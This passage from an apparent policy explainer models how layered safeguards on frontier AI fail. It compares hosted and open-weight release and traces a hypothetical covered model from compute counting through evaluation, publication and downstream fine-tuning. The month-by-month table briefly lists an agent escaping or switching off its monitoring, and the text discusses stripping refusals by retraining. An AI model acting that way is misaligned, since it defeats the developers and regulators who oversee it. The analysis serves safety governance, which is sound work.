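Publishing the weights removes the account checks and the monitoring. If the other two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, both fail in 1 of 100 cases (0.1 × 0.1). The actual rate under open release would be higher, because refusals are so easy to train away that they would fail far more than 10% of the time.

Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the evaluation was wrong. For example, the testers might have concluded that the model couldn't help anyone design a virus when it could. That one mistake would defeat all four safeguards, because the developer would leave virology in the training data and wouldn't train the model to refuse questions about it, restrict those questions to approved accounts, or set its monitoring software to flag them.

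With the shared flaw, the chance of total failure is 5% plus 95% of the earlier figure:

| Chance of a shared flaw | Hosted, four safeguards | Published, two safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

When the evaluation has a 5% chance of being mistaken, nearly all the risk from the hosted model comes from this shared flaw. A fifth safeguard that also depended on the evaluation would barely reduce that risk, but halving the chance of a mistaken evaluation would cut the total from 5.0% to 2.5%.

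The table can mislead someone who looks only at ratios. Publication makes failure 100 times as likely without a shared flaw, but only about a fifth more likely with a 5% flaw. Yet in both cases it adds nearly one percentage point to the chance of failure, or close to 100 more failures in every 10,000 cases. The ratio is smaller with the flaw because a bad evaluation makes hosted access more dangerous than it looks, not because it makes open release safer.

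The figures also leave out what happens after someone finds the mistake. Only a host can correct it for every user, so the same 5% flaw is likely to cause more harm in a published model.

The layers of real regimes share many flaws. Khan's commentary points out that four seemingly separate protections in OpenAI's federal blueprint (severe-risk tests, outside audits, public reports and procurement rules) all rely on evaluation methods and qualified assessors that don't yet exist. Two verifiers provide little more protection than one if they use the same test questions, or if both hope for next year's contract from the developer.

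A regulator can make layers more independent by having a second team test the model with its own methods before seeing the first team's results. It can also favour controls that work even if the evaluation was wrong. For example, a seller of synthetic DNA can check every order against a list of dangerous sequences without knowing what any model can do. Limits on how much data can leave a server also work regardless of test scores.

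### One open release from start to finish

A hypothetical California developer earned $800 million last year and plans to publish its next model. In this example, the state has a full regime, including security rules, worst-case tests, a licensed verifier and a regulator that can refuse publication within 30 days.

| Month | Decision | How it could fail | Who could still correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
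| January | The developer decides whether the law covers the model | It leaves out some of the computing power and stays below the threshold | The regulator, if it audits the figure |
| March | The developer sets its security rules for the weights | A thief copies the weights during training | Nobody |
| May | Managers allow staff to use the model internally | An agent gets out, or switches off its monitoring | The developer, once it notices |
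| July | A team tests the model's worst-case abilities | The team retrains the model too lightly, or the test environment leaks | The verifier |
| August | The verifier judges the tests | It repeats the developer's mistakes | The regulator |
| September | The regulator allows or refuses publication | It runs out of time, or lacks the evidence to refuse | The developer, by waiting |
| October | The developer publishes the weights | Someone finds a danger the next day | Nobody, for existing copies |
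| November | An outsider decides how to retrain the model, and publishes the result | The new version is more dangerous, and nobody has to test it | Download sites, in part |
| December | Officials respond to a report of misuse | The order binds the developer but not people with copies | Defenders outside AI |

In January the developer plans to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations, including 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data. The law counts all of them, so the model exceeds the threshold of 10^26 and is covered. If the law let the developer exclude the artificial data, the total would be only 9 × 10^25, and none of the later checks would happen. The security measures hold, and internal use causes no problems.

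In July, the test team removes the model's refusals and retrains it on biology, but makes the mistake of using a small set of public documents. The model scores 15% on a test where the danger mark is 20%. It would have scored 25% if the team had retrained it on detailed laboratory records.

In August the verifier runs the same test on the same retrained model and gets 15% again. The regulator now has two reports that agree. If the law puts the burden of proof on the government, the regulator has almost no grounds to refuse, and in September it lets the 30 days run out. Every official has followed the rules, and the developer publishes the weights in October.

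A biology company downloads the model, retrains it on its own laboratory records for ordinary research and publishes the improved version. METR warned during its review of gpt-oss that OpenAI's assumptions left out this route to harm. The company used far too little computing power to count as a new developer, so it doesn't have to test the version it publishes.

In December a DNA seller refuses an order that matches its list of dangerous sequences and reports the customer. Investigators find the improved model on the customer's computer. The state issues an emergency order. The developer stops offering its model and the main download sites remove both versions, but people who already have copies keep them.

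The DNA seller caught the order because its check didn't depend on the July test. The verifier could have caught the error four months earlier, before publication, by retraining the model with its own data instead of repeating the developer's test.
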